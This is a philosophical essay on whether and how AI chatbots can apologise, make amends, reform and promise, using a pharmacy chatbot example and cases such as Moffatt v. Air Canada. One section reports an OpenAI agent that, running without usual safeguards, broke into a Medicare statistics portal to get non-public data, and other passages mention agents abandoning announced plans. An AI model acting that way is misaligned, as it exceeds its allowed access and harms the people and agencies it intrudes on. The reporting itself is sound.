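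### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. According to the constitution, Claude should care about the consequences of what it does, "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes", and try to learn and grow from them as an ethically mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. The constitution's standards of good professional work also include honesty about what one did and didn't do and about any mistakes one made.

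This is closer to what the customer needs than the contrition chatbots often offer. It calls for an admission and concern for the consequences, and it discourages grovelling. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid even white lies. Since Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Claude experiences anything, "I feel terrible about this" would be risky for it to say, even if the customer might like to hear it.

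Learning from mistakes is harder for a system whose memory is limited to one conversation. If Claude told the customer that it would be more careful in future, it would be claiming an ability it may not have.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot runs on Claude and the customer reopens Monday's conversation. The chatbot could tell him that its advice was wrong, that the two medicines interact, and that he should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking any more of either. It could also say that it can't stop the same mistake in other conversations, and tell him how to report it to the company. This would acknowledge the facts, the harm and the duty to give safe advice, and withdraw the advice, without claiming remorse or promising to reform.

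In a new conversation with no record, the chatbot could say only that it can't see what it told him, and that if it said the two were safe together, it was wrong. That "if" would be accurate because the chatbot doesn't know what it said, whereas a similar "if" from the operator of MJ Rathbun was an evasion because the harm was there for anyone to read.

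## Making amends, and who can make them

After the chatbot tells the customer that its advice was wrong, he still has a doctor's bill and four days of missed work, and he may wonder what else it got wrong. Amends are what a wrongdoer does, beyond apologising, to repair the harm and the relationship. Anyone with money could pay the bill, but it is less obvious that just anyone could restore his confidence in the advice.

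### Debts and relationships

The philosopher Richard Swinburne, in *Responsibility and Atonement* (1989), compares wrongdoing to running up a debt to the victim. Paying it off, which he calls atonement, can take four things:

- *Repentance.* The wrongdoer disowns what she did and resolves not to do it again.
- *Apology.* She disowns it to the victim.
- *Reparation.* She undoes as much of the harm as she can, or gives the victim something of equal value.
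- *Penance.* She gives him something more, at a cost to herself, to show that she means it.

A minor wrong may need only some of these, and within limits the victim can decide how much to ask for. Swinburne also thinks a person can owe something for a wrong she did unknowingly. If the clerk read both labels carefully and still gave dangerous advice, she has little to repent of, but she may owe the customer the cost of the doctor's visit.

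Swinburne acknowledges that other people can help with much of this. A friend can persuade the clerk that she was wrong, suggest what to say and lend her the money. But the clerk has to take what her friend gives her and offer it to the customer. If the pharmacy's insurer pays the doctor without telling the clerk, the customer is compensated but she has made no reparation. Help from others is important to Swinburne as a Christian, because he thinks that people can offer God the life and death of Christ as the reparation and penance they couldn't manage themselves.

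Other people can help less with penance. If the clerk spends her day off driving across town to fetch a safe replacement, the customer learns something about how seriously she takes his illness. If her manager hands her a gift voucher to pass on, he learns little about that. Swinburne could reply that accepting help and passing it on also shows something, but it shows less. And a friend can't repent of Monday's advice on the clerk's behalf.

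In *Making Amends* (2009), Linda Radzik thinks the aim of amends is to restore a moral relationship. The wrongdoer, the victim and their community can then again regard one another as moral equals and trust one another to behave decently, though they needn't become friends. She thinks the comparison with debt misses this aim, because a wrongdoer who paid in full but still despised her victim would have put nothing right between them. The wrongdoer works towards restoring the relationship by improving morally, communicating respectfully with the victim and repairing the harm.

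Swinburne would agree that payment without repentance is incomplete, so the two views often recommend the same conduct. But the customer will need medicines again, and he and the other people in the queue want to know what will happen the next time they ask about them. Radzik's view explains more directly why the clerk must also repair their trust.

Her manager could provide some of the reassurance. If he introduced a rule that a pharmacist must check every answer about interactions, the customer would have good reason to rely on the counter, whoever was behind it, but no more reason than before to rely on the clerk herself. That may not bother someone who is only choosing a pharmacy. If the customer's sister had given him the advice, though, a rule probably wouldn't satisfy him, because he would want her to have changed.

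### What the chatbot can do on Friday

Suppose the customer reopens Monday's conversation. The chatbot can withdraw the advice, ask whether he is still taking either medicine, tell him which symptoms need urgent attention, and draft a note for his doctor listing what he took and when. If he is still taking the pills, nothing would help him more. But the clerk's colleague or another company's chatbot could do the same with the log, and their help would be just as useful to him even though they didn't give Monday's advice.

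After that, the chatbot soon runs out of things to offer. The clerk might remember on Saturday that one of the medicines stays in the body for weeks, and ring him. A conversation-bounded chatbot does nothing until he types again. (Software can prompt an agent on a schedule, as it did with Paul's heartbeats, but then a developer has decided that the agent should follow things up.)

The chatbot also owns nothing. If it offers the customer a refund, the money is the company's, and a tribunal may hold the company liable for what its chatbot says, as one did with Air Canada. A long apology would use the company's electricity and the customer's time. Because the chatbot gives up nothing of its own in either case, it has no obvious way to do penance.

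The most serious limit is still that it can't correct other instances. It could truthfully say that it will take the interaction into account for the rest of this conversation, but he may well ask his next question in a new one.

### Is retraining reform or repair?

The developer can change how every instance answers by retraining the weights. Suppose it does this over a weekend, and from Monday the model gives correct advice about interactions in every conversation. We could say that the offender has reformed or that a faulty device has been repaired.

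The best case for calling retraining reform is that it changes what produced the bad advice. A person reforms when the habits and judgements behind the wrongdoing change for good, and retraining changes the nearest thing a model has to these. Last week the chatbot's answer didn't take enough account of the interaction between the two medicines, and now it does, however the customer words his question. Somebody else brought about the change, but that is often true of people. The clerk's manager may send her on a course, and if she comes back reading labels properly, she deserves credit even though the course wasn't her idea. A model can even contribute to its own retraining. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using written principles, and the developer then trains it on the rewritten versions. The pharmacy chatbot's developer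 could ask it what was wrong with the advice and train it on the answer.

The case for calling retraining repair rather than reform depends on how the change comes about. Hieronymi's pill removed resentment without producing forgiveness, and a pill that removed the clerk's carelessness while she slept would give the pharmacy a safer clerk without her having reformed. Retraining looks a lot like the pill. The developer decides that a change is needed, chooses the examples and adjusts the model's parameters. The same procedure could have made the model more reckless, and no step requires the model to find fault with what it did. Even when the model criticises its own replies, the developer chooses the principles and decides whether to use the results.

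It is also unclear who would have reformed. If we attribute the advice to the instance, that instance produced some text and stopped, so it had no chance to reform. If we attribute it to the weights, the developer has altered a copy of them and may keep the originals, which would still produce the same advice.

For now, "repair" seems a more accurate word for retraining than "reform". The retrained model may judge the old advice differently without having reached that judgment by considering that advice. The case for calling retraining reform would be much stronger if a system's own recognition of an error changed how it acted in other conversations later, without someone at the company deciding each time that it should. The next customer will be just as safe either way, but if retraining is a repair, it is evidence about the people who ordered it. A company that corrects the advice on this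 one pair of medicines because a customer complained has changed much less than one that starts testing other pairs.

### Owing reasons to the people affected

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes without much argument that only humans can be responsible for what AI systems do, because the systems lack freedom and awareness. He starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that a responsible person must have control over what she does and know what she is doing.

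AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Many people contribute to a system over many years, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", such as sensors and older software that interact in ways nobody planned. Some contributors may have an interest in misrepresenting what they did. Developers may know how a system works in general but be unable to explain how it reached a particular result. If a judge lengthens a prison term on a program's advice but can't explain the basis for that advice, then in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing.

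Coeckelbergh thinks better software for judges isn't enough, because the prisoner is affected by the decision and can rightly ask the judge why she made it. He calls such people "responsibility patients", and holds that those who develop and use AI owe them reasons. A system's technical explanations are valuable because they help humans give those reasons. The humans don't have to list every cause, only what the other person needs to know. A printout of the weights wouldn't help the pharmacy customer, but being told "we tested it on common medicines, and yours wasn't one of them" might. Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to automate decisions at all when they are made too fast for anyone to ask why in time, as in high-frequency trading.

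This gives the customer someone to ask, though mainly about the decision to let the chatbot advise people, and not about that particular yes.

In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2023), Coeckelbergh adds that humans have a "narrative responsibility" to make sense of what happens. Technologies shape the stories people tell about events, but he insists that humans have to do the interpreting, sometimes against what a system suggests. On this view, the pharmacy chatbot's developers would owe the customer an understandable story about how it came to answer such questions, including any doubts they had and what they did about them. A coherent story wouldn't be enough, since J's story about his railway career was also coherent.

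De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues, in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*, object that such approaches don't explain how particular people come to be held responsible in practice. They draw on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who wrote about how stories attribute actions to the people who did them. Digital systems record who did what, where and when as they run, unlike a murderer's knife, which may carry traces but no such record. Those records could help the company find out who approved the chatbot. They could also mislead it, because the engineer who installed an update leaves a clearer trace than the executive who told everyone to hurry.

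### Taking responsibility when nobody was at fault

Suppose the company tested its chatbot thoroughly and the yes was a very rare error. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), David Enoch discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Enoch doesn't think the driver is responsible for the death, but he thinks something would be wrong with the driver if he pointed this out and drove on. In Enoch's view, the driver ought to *take* responsibility, and by taking it he becomes responsible, much as making a promise gives a person a duty she didn't have before.

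A person can't take responsibility in this way for just any event. A passer-by who announced that he was taking responsibility for the child's death would only puzzle people. The event has to be at the edge of the person's agency, in what Enoch calls its penumbra, as a young child's behaviour may be for a parent. A chatbot's errors plausibly fall in the penumbra of its developer's agency, because the company built the chatbot, offered it to the public and earns money from it, although nobody there decided what each answer would say.

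Enoch's idea fits a company that skipped the tests, or the operator who left the matplotlib agent unsupervised, less well, because they are already responsible for their negligence. If they speak of "taking" responsibility, they make something they owe sound voluntary.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI simply by saying so, as they can when giving permission. He grants, for the sake of argument, that some systems cause harm for which nobody is otherwise responsible. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander should accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under her command do. Kiener rejects this and argues instead that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened.

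His weaker version is easier to accept. Resentment is a response to how someone has behaved, and the commander's declaration doesn't make her behaviour any worse, but a person can undertake to answer for something. This differs slightly from Angela Smith's answerability, which depends on whose judgement an act reflects. If a manager at the chatbot company declares herself answerable for the chatbot's yes on Monday, that doesn't make the yes reflect her judgement. But she can find out what happened, say whether the company stands by it, and defend or disavow the decisions that led to it. She needs access and authority to do this. If the company instead named a junior employee who could neither read the logs nor switch the chatbot off, that employee could only listen to customers' complaints.

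### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In 2026, OpenAI had to answer publicly for what one of its agents had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

- *19 June, Australian time.* An internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.
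- *By 12 August.* OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- *10 September.* OpenAI emailed an address at which Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public. It described how the model had got in, and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. It also offered to brief the agency's security staff.
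- *11 September.* The agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. It took nine days from the sending of the email for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach.

By 29 September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

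Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. He says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He adds in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff had seen a technical problem and so contacted their technical counterparts. He admitted that the breach shouldn't have happened and that OpenAI should have told the government much sooner, and he didn't offer either explanation as a justification. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. That is to the company's credit, but it also makes the four weeks between finding the breach and reporting it harder to excuse.

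Kwon offered mostly reform. OpenAI would notify those affected even when it had only partial information, and it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and the company had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Despite the expense, the review is hardly penance, because OpenAI needs the results itself. He apparently offered nothing for the time that Australian officials had spent on the breach, and he suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites.

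Kwon answered much better for the delay than for the break-in. People at OpenAI had chosen to wait, so he could give their reasons and say that those reasons weren't good enough. He called the break-in to the portal accidental, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen it. The company can still answer for its own decisions, such as running an agent without the usual safeguards and not watching it closely enough to notice the break-in for nearly two months. Coeckelbergh would say it owes Australians its reasons for those decisions.

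The best evidence of reform is that, according to Kwon, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than four weeks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has become better at preventing break-ins.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, while still calling OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the recommendations include mandatory reporting by AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation's more cautious wording, that the government should "consider"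 such reporting. The government plans to legislate in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose penalties. So far it has released the recommendations without the findings behind them.

OpenAI itself may face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-assisted digest of other outlets' reports, says that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government will consider a new offence for future cases. According to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays the Guardian, it would cover developers whose models carry out harmful acts if the developers had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Depending on how parliament drafts it, the offence could fit Duff's account of offences and defences. The developer would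 have to answer for the harm, and proof of reasonable steps would be an adequate answer.

### Obligations for the agent itself

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest giving some AI agents obligations of their own. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, as they do on companies, and they think societies can confer parts of it separately. A law could let an agent make contracts and let courts sanction it for breaking them, without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious. The proposal makes most sense for agents whose owners are dead or impossible to find. Maritime law provides a precedent by allowing a claimant to sue a ship when its owner is out of reach.

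If the pharmacy chatbot had to hold a fund, for example, it would own something, at least in law, and the customer could claim his doctor's bill from the fund. But an insurer could have provided the same compensation, and the payment wouldn't show that anything had reformed.

Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, written by a bioethicist in response to the matplotlib affair, warns that personhood for agents would permit "responsibility laundering", in which people blame an agent that can't really bear a sanction, repair the damage or live with the consequences. The essay proposes that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who sets limits on what it may do, can switch it off at any time, and remains answerable even if it exceeds those limits. The rule is meant for people like the matplotlib agent's anonymous operator.

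The objection is strong when an obligation on the agent replaces an obligation on a person. A company could give its chatbot a $1,000 fund and refer every injured customer to it, much as some owners avoid liability by operating through companies with no assets. The comparison with ships doesn't support this arrangement, because the owner of a seized ship loses the use of it. But Leibo and colleagues needn't defend it. The law could let customers collect from the agent's fund first, so that they get their money sooner, and hold the company liable for the rest.

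Agents with no person responsible for them are a harder case for both sides. A human-of-record rule works only if people obey it before they release an agent, and those who want to avoid responsibility are the least likely to. Once such an agent is running, its victims are better off if they can claim against its fund than if they have no one to claim against. But if the law made it easy to run agents on those terms, more people might release them without taking responsibility for them.

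## Promising, and keeping a promise across conversations

On Friday the clerk might also promise the customer that she will read both labels next time. Her account of Monday and the money for his doctor's bill concern what she has already done, as does an apology, except for its commitment to reform. A promise makes her answerable for what she does later. If she only glances at his boxes in March, he can ask why she broke her promise, and she will owe him an answer even if the medicines turn out to be safe.

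By March she may be tired of the job, or of him. A promise is useful only if it holds despite such changes, so we need to know what has to stay the same about a person between making a promise and keeping it.

### Keeping one's word while changing

In *Oneself as Another* (1990), Paul Ricoeur distinguishes two kinds of identity, which he calls *idem* and *ipse*. *Idem*, or sameness, is what police establish when they match fingerprints and what a customer relies on when he recognises a clerk's face. *Ipse*, or selfhood, belongs to someone who can answer "Who did this?" or "Who will do it?" by saying "I".

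Ricoeur describes two ways in which a person lasts through time. One is character, the habits and traits by which others recognise her over the years. In character, sameness and selfhood are hard to separate, since the clerk's cheerfulness both stays the same and is part of who she is. The other is keeping her word, where selfhood doesn't depend on sameness. She may have lost her cheerfulness by March and still read both labels because she said she would. Ricoeur calls this self-constancy, which means behaving so that other people can count on her. He places narrative identity between the two, since a life story includes both a person's lasting traits and the times she kept her word in spite of them. MacIntyre's subject has to account for the story so far, and someone who promises also has to account for a part she has told another person to expect.

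Ricoeur, drawing on the philosopher Gabriel Marcel, warns that constancy can turn into stubbornness. A woman who keeps her promise to visit a sick friend every Sunday only so that nobody can call her unreliable has stopped thinking about her friend. In Ricoeur's view, she should keep it because her friend is counting on her.

Self-constancy shows when there is some reason to give way. A chatbot with fixed weights stays the same more reliably than any clerk, but so does a printed leaflet, and nobody thinks a leaflet is keeping its word. Even an unchanged model meets reasons to give way, for example when a customer pushes it. Most of the models in Wu's experiment gave up their choices under open pressure, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found coding agents departing from plans they had announced. Neither result is quite a broken promise, because the models hadn't promised to stand firm and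 an agent may have good reason to change a plan. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a chatbot will do something because it said it would.

Friedrich Nietzsche asks in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) how an animal could have become able to make promises. He thinks forgetting is healthy because it clears the mind for new things. To make promises, people had to develop an opposing capacity, which he calls a memory of the will. A person with this capacity continues to will what she once willed, rather than merely being unable to get rid of an impression. Her "I will" stays connected to the deed even if a great deal happens in between.

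The clerk could therefore remember her promise word for word and still lack a memory of the will, if remembering it made no difference to what she did. Stored notes alone give a chatbot only the words. But people also use notes to keep promises. Suppose the clerk has Mr Thompson's condition and finds a card on which she once wrote "read both labels". If she takes this as her own resolution and acts on it, it would be harsh to deny that she has kept her promise, even though she had to form the will again from the card. A chatbot that acts on a note in its context window might be doing something similar, or it might be following the note as it would any other instruction. We may be unable to tell which from its behaviour.

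### Why promises bind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes David Hume comparing promising to transubstantiation, because a few words and an intention seem to create a new duty. Philosophers have tried to explain this in several ways, and their explanations require different things of the promiser.

Some think that people have a *normative power* to bind themselves by declaring that they are bound. Joseph Raz bases this power on its value to the people who have it, since it lets them commit themselves to others and so cooperate with them. David Owens bases it on what the other person gains. If the clerk promises the customer a lift home, the customer gains the right to require her to drive him, and Owens thinks people often want that sort of authority for its own sake.

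Raz extends normative powers to institutions, so the company behind the chatbot could have such a power. It is less clear that the chatbot could. On Owens's account, a chatbot's promise would give the customer authority over what it does, but the company writes its standing instructions and can change them overnight. The chatbot can't give the customer control over a decision that belongs to the company. An employee has the same problem if she promises a refund that only her manager may approve.

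Scanlon explains promises through the expectations they create. Roughly, his principle applies when one person intentionally leads another to expect that she will do something, knows that he wants to be assured of it, and aims to assure him, and both of them know all this. She must then do what she said, unless he releases her or she has some special justification. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a promise invites the other person to rely on it and plan around it. Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood argue that it invites him to trust the promisor, which involves some faith in her character.

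The customer can meet his side of these conditions whatever the chatbot is, because he may expect a reminder and plan his day around it. The other side requires knowledge and aims, and people dispute whether chatbots have them. The company could have both if it designs its chatbot to reassure people and knows that they believe what it says.

However, Scanlon's theory has trouble with promises that nobody believes. He discusses a "Profligate Pal" who has broken so many promises that his friends no longer expect him to keep any. If the obligation comes from their expectation, the pal seems to have escaped it by being unreliable. By the same reasoning, a company could free itself of obligations by letting its chatbot break promises until users stopped taking them seriously.

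Critics also object that the theory is circular. The customer expects the clerk to read the labels because she is obliged to, but according to the theory she is obliged to because he expects it. With a chatbot, he may have a separate reason to expect it to do what it promised, such as a list of scheduled reminders on his screen. That would avoid the circle, but he would then be relying on the software, as he relies on an alarm clock, and the chatbot's promise would add little.

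A third explanation treats promising as a *convention*, or social practice. John Rawls says this practice has a rule that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X unless an excuse applies. Someone who has voluntarily taken advantage of a fair practice has to do her part; otherwise she is free-riding. A chatbot can produce the words, but it is hard to say what advantage it has taken. The company clearly benefits, because a chatbot that people believe is worth more. Hume emphasised that people have an interest in being known to keep their word. An instance that nobody will talk to again has no reputation to protect, though the company does. Scanlon objects that free-riding wrongs everyone in the practice equally, whereas breaking a promise mainly wrongs the person to whom it was made.

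### Promises that nobody means

Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that each of these theories leaves out some real promises. A notoriously unreliable friend who promises to repay a loan still ought to repay it, though nobody expects him to. A promise to a dying woman still binds after her death, when she can no longer hold any authority over the person who made it. And two strangers from different societies who share no practice of promising might still promise, across a river, to return each other's hunting weapons.

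Liberman thinks that what all promises have in common is the state of mind they express, which is a resolution. Her argument has four steps:

1. To promise to do something is to express a resolution to do it, on condition that the other person accepts.
2. A resolution of this kind commits a person to acting on it, other things being equal.
3. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that go with it, whether or not she is really in that state.
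4. So a promise commits the person who makes it even if she never resolved to keep it.

A resolution is firmer than an ordinary intention. Someone who intends to see a friend's band because she has nothing better to do can change her mind when a better offer comes, but not if she has promised to go. Liberman also imagines a person who eats pizza every day and resolves to try a Thai restaurant, then goes for pizza because it is easier. Eating pizza is reasonable, but by giving up the resolution so lightly she undermines a plan she cares about. When a resolution depends on someone else's acceptance, it gives him some control over the plan, and Liberman thinks this explains why he in particular may resent her if she drops it.

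She defends the third step less fully, arguing that people can't read minds, so it would be unfair to make them work out which speakers are sincere. She also points to other things people do with words, such as apologising. A student who apologises for using his phone in class only because he fears for his grade still has to put the phone away.

This theory may not apply to chatbots, because Liberman also thinks that a person has to recognise that she is making a promise in order to make one, just as she has to know that she is giving something away in order to make a gift. It is doubtful whether a chatbot recognises that it is making a promise. Otherwise the theory would suit chatbots well. The customer could hold a chatbot to its word without first finding out whether it has resolutions, and the argument from fairness is even stronger here, since he is less able to judge a chatbot's sincerity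 than a clerk's.

An insincere promisor has to act as if she had resolved to keep her promise, and she can do so because she will still be there when it comes due. Liberman thinks resolutions commit people because people need coherent long-term plans, but a chatbot confined to one conversation has no plans that outlast it. On her theory, the chatbot doesn't have to mean what it promises, but something still has to be able to carry out the promise.

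The obligation Liberman describes is fairly weak. Her example is a passenger on a delayed plane who promises the stranger next to her that she will write the airline a bad review. If she doesn't bother, she has failed him slightly. Promises matter more when people plan around them, for the reasons the other theories give.

### Whether a chatbot can promise at all

Promising is a speech act, something people do by speaking, like asserting or warning. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't perform any speech acts because they don't understand causes.

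Tiehen illustrates the problem with church records from Murcia in Spain. On any given day, rain was 71 percent more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. This figure alone doesn't show whether the prayers brought the rain. The economists who studied the records think droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that no system can learn causes from such statistics unless it starts with some assumptions about causes, and that standard language models start with none.

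He also argues that understanding other minds means having a theory of what mental states cause, for example that fear makes people run away. A system that doesn't understand causes can't have such a theory, so it has no concept of a belief or an intention. On the account of speech acts he favours, a speaker has to aim to produce a belief in the listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that aim. A system with no concept of belief can't have that aim, so a chatbot that writes "I promise" hasn't made a promise.

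Models do well on tests of this ability. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93 percent of questions about six layers of mental states (what one person thinks another hopes, and so on), while humans got 82 percent right. Tiehen replies that a model can answer such questions correctly by learning how words such as "belief" and "hope" are used together, without understanding what beliefs and hopes do.

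His first premise seems the weakest. The text that models learn from includes reports of experiments and explanations of what caused the results, as well as records of what followed what. Developers also train some models by letting them act and see what happens. A coding agent that changes one line and runs the test again is intervening, which is what Pearl thinks passive statistics leave out. Tiehen accepts that Pearl's claim is controversial, and that his own argument may fail if a speech act is defined by the state of mind it expresses. Liberman's theory defines promising in this way, but her requirement that promisors recognise what they are doing may bring his objection back, because it is hard to see how anything could recognise a promise without some idea of another person accepting it.

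Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, are more optimistic. They replace intentions, some of which may require consciousness, with objectives, which may not. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, but we can explain what it does without supposing that it represents anything to itself. They would credit a machine with beliefs if it met four conditions:

- It has representations in the form of statements, such as "The marble is in the bowl".
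- It treats them as matching how the world is.
- It is complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from, say, dice.
- It can draw conclusions from them, such as that the marble isn't in the cup.

A machine has an objective if it meets similar conditions for representations of how the world is to be changed.

Such a machine could then speak as a proxy. A tax official who writes to tell a Missouri resident that he owes another $198 is speaking for the state, and Green and Michel doubt that she needs the elaborate aims Tiehen requires. They imagine police robots that stop speeding drivers, ask for an explanation and choose between a warning and a small fine. The robots would perform speech acts on behalf of the police department, so long as they stayed within what the department is committed to. Green and Michel claim only that such machines are possible. They offer their conditions as sufficient,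 not necessary, and doubt that the approach works for every speech act. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, had already suggested using the idea of proxy speech to settle who is responsible, by law or by convention.

On this account, the chatbot could promise the customer a refund under the pharmacy's published policy, much as a cashier could. It is less clear what happens when a chatbot offers a refund that no policy allows.

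Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that proxies can't explain everything chatbots say. He imagines "Alexa 2.0", an assistant that keeps learning about its owner after he buys it. The assistant promises to order a new product as soon as the product comes out, but doesn't. The owner complains to Amazon, whose technicians find no defect, because the device is supposed to make mistakes while it learns. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible, since it can't explain the failure and couldn't have controlled it. But then nobody seems to owe the owner the obligation that a promise creates.

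Löhr presents this as a dilemma. We can say that the assistant never promised anything, but he thinks we then have no words for what it did. Or we can widen our notion of responsibility so that the assistant itself can be responsible, which he prefers.

Löhr concludes too quickly that, because Amazon can't explain the failure, it has nothing to answer for. Amazon chose to sell a device that makes promises it can't yet reliably keep, and it could have designed the device to say only that it would try. His example also depends on a system that keeps learning. The pharmacy chatbot doesn't, so its developer can rerun the conversation to investigate.

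We may also have better words for what chatbots do than Löhr fears. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens considers emails containing promises, orders or job offers that a person or a program might have written. If only a human author can make a promise, people can no longer be confident that an emailed promise is one. Cousens suggests looking at what the words contribute to the "conversational score" instead of at the speaker's intention. The score is roughly a running record of what has happened in a conversation and what follows from it. By that standard, a chatbot's promise can count as a promise. But when the customer starts a new conversation, the chatbot has no record of the old one, so the customer may be the only one who still knows what was promised.

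If we do widen responsibility, we can widen only part of it. The customer could point out to the chatbot that it has just done what it promised not to do, and expect it to stop, without resenting it or asking it for money. The chatbot would then be answerable in something like the way people are, but only people would be liable to blame.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's assurance about a refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot wrote that someone who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The same reply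 linked to a page of the website that gave the opposite rule, that the lower fare could not be claimed after travel.

Moffatt flew both ways at full price and applied for a refund within days. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

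Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

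The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had given misleading information through negligence, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on this and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but didn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (The ruling contains two arithmetical slips of $10 each, both in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

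Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care over what it told customers, and what Moffatt had lost by believing it. He didn't ask whether the chatbot could make a promise, or whether the airline had bound itself to pay the refund. His approach resembles Thomson's view that the wrong lies in letting down someone who has relied on one's word. Moffatt was awarded about as much as he would have received if the airline had honoured the chatbot's offer. But the two approaches would give different results for a customer who learned the real rule before buying a ticket. He would have lost nothing by believing the chatbot, so he would have no claim of this kind, though he could still complain that the airline had gone back on its word.

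The case also shows a limit of the proxy account. The chatbot contradicted the airline's policy, so it wasn't carrying out a commitment the airline already had. The tribunal held the airline responsible anyway, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website and let customers rely on it.

### Four promises

The pharmacy chatbot might make the customer four promises on Friday. The first is not to mention his weight again in this conversation. The second is to remind him next Friday to ring his doctor, although it has no way to send a reminder. The third is the same as the second, except that the chatbot's software includes a scheduler and stored notes. The fourth is that no instance of the chatbot will ever again tell anyone that the two medicines are safe together.

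| Promise | What carries it | Who can keep it | What counts as breach | Who could be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to mention his weight | The text in the context window | The instance | Raising the subject without good reason | The chatbot, in the same conversation |
| A reminder, with no means of sending one | Nothing that can act next Friday | Nobody | The silence on Friday, though the fault lies in making the promise | The company |
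| A reminder, with a scheduler and notes | The note and the scheduled task | The deployed system, through a new instance | No reminder, or a wrong one, without an excuse | The company, or a chatbot that can read the note |
| That no instance will repeat the advice | Training, standing instructions and filters | The developer, imperfectly | One repetition in any conversation | The company |

The chatbot can easily keep the first promise, because the promise stays in its context window unless the conversation becomes very long. If the promise drops out and the chatbot then mentions the customer's weight, it has still broken its promise, though it has much the same excuse as a person who forgot. The customer can restore the promise to the context by quoting it, and the chatbot can then start keeping it again.

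He can also release the chatbot by asking about his weight himself. But if he asks about a medicine whose safe dose depends on weight, the chatbot should raise the subject and acknowledge that it had said it wouldn't, because on most theories of promising a more serious duty can override a promise. If he reopens the conversation after the company has replaced the model, the new model can read the promise and honour it, as the clerk's colleague might if she took over at the counter.

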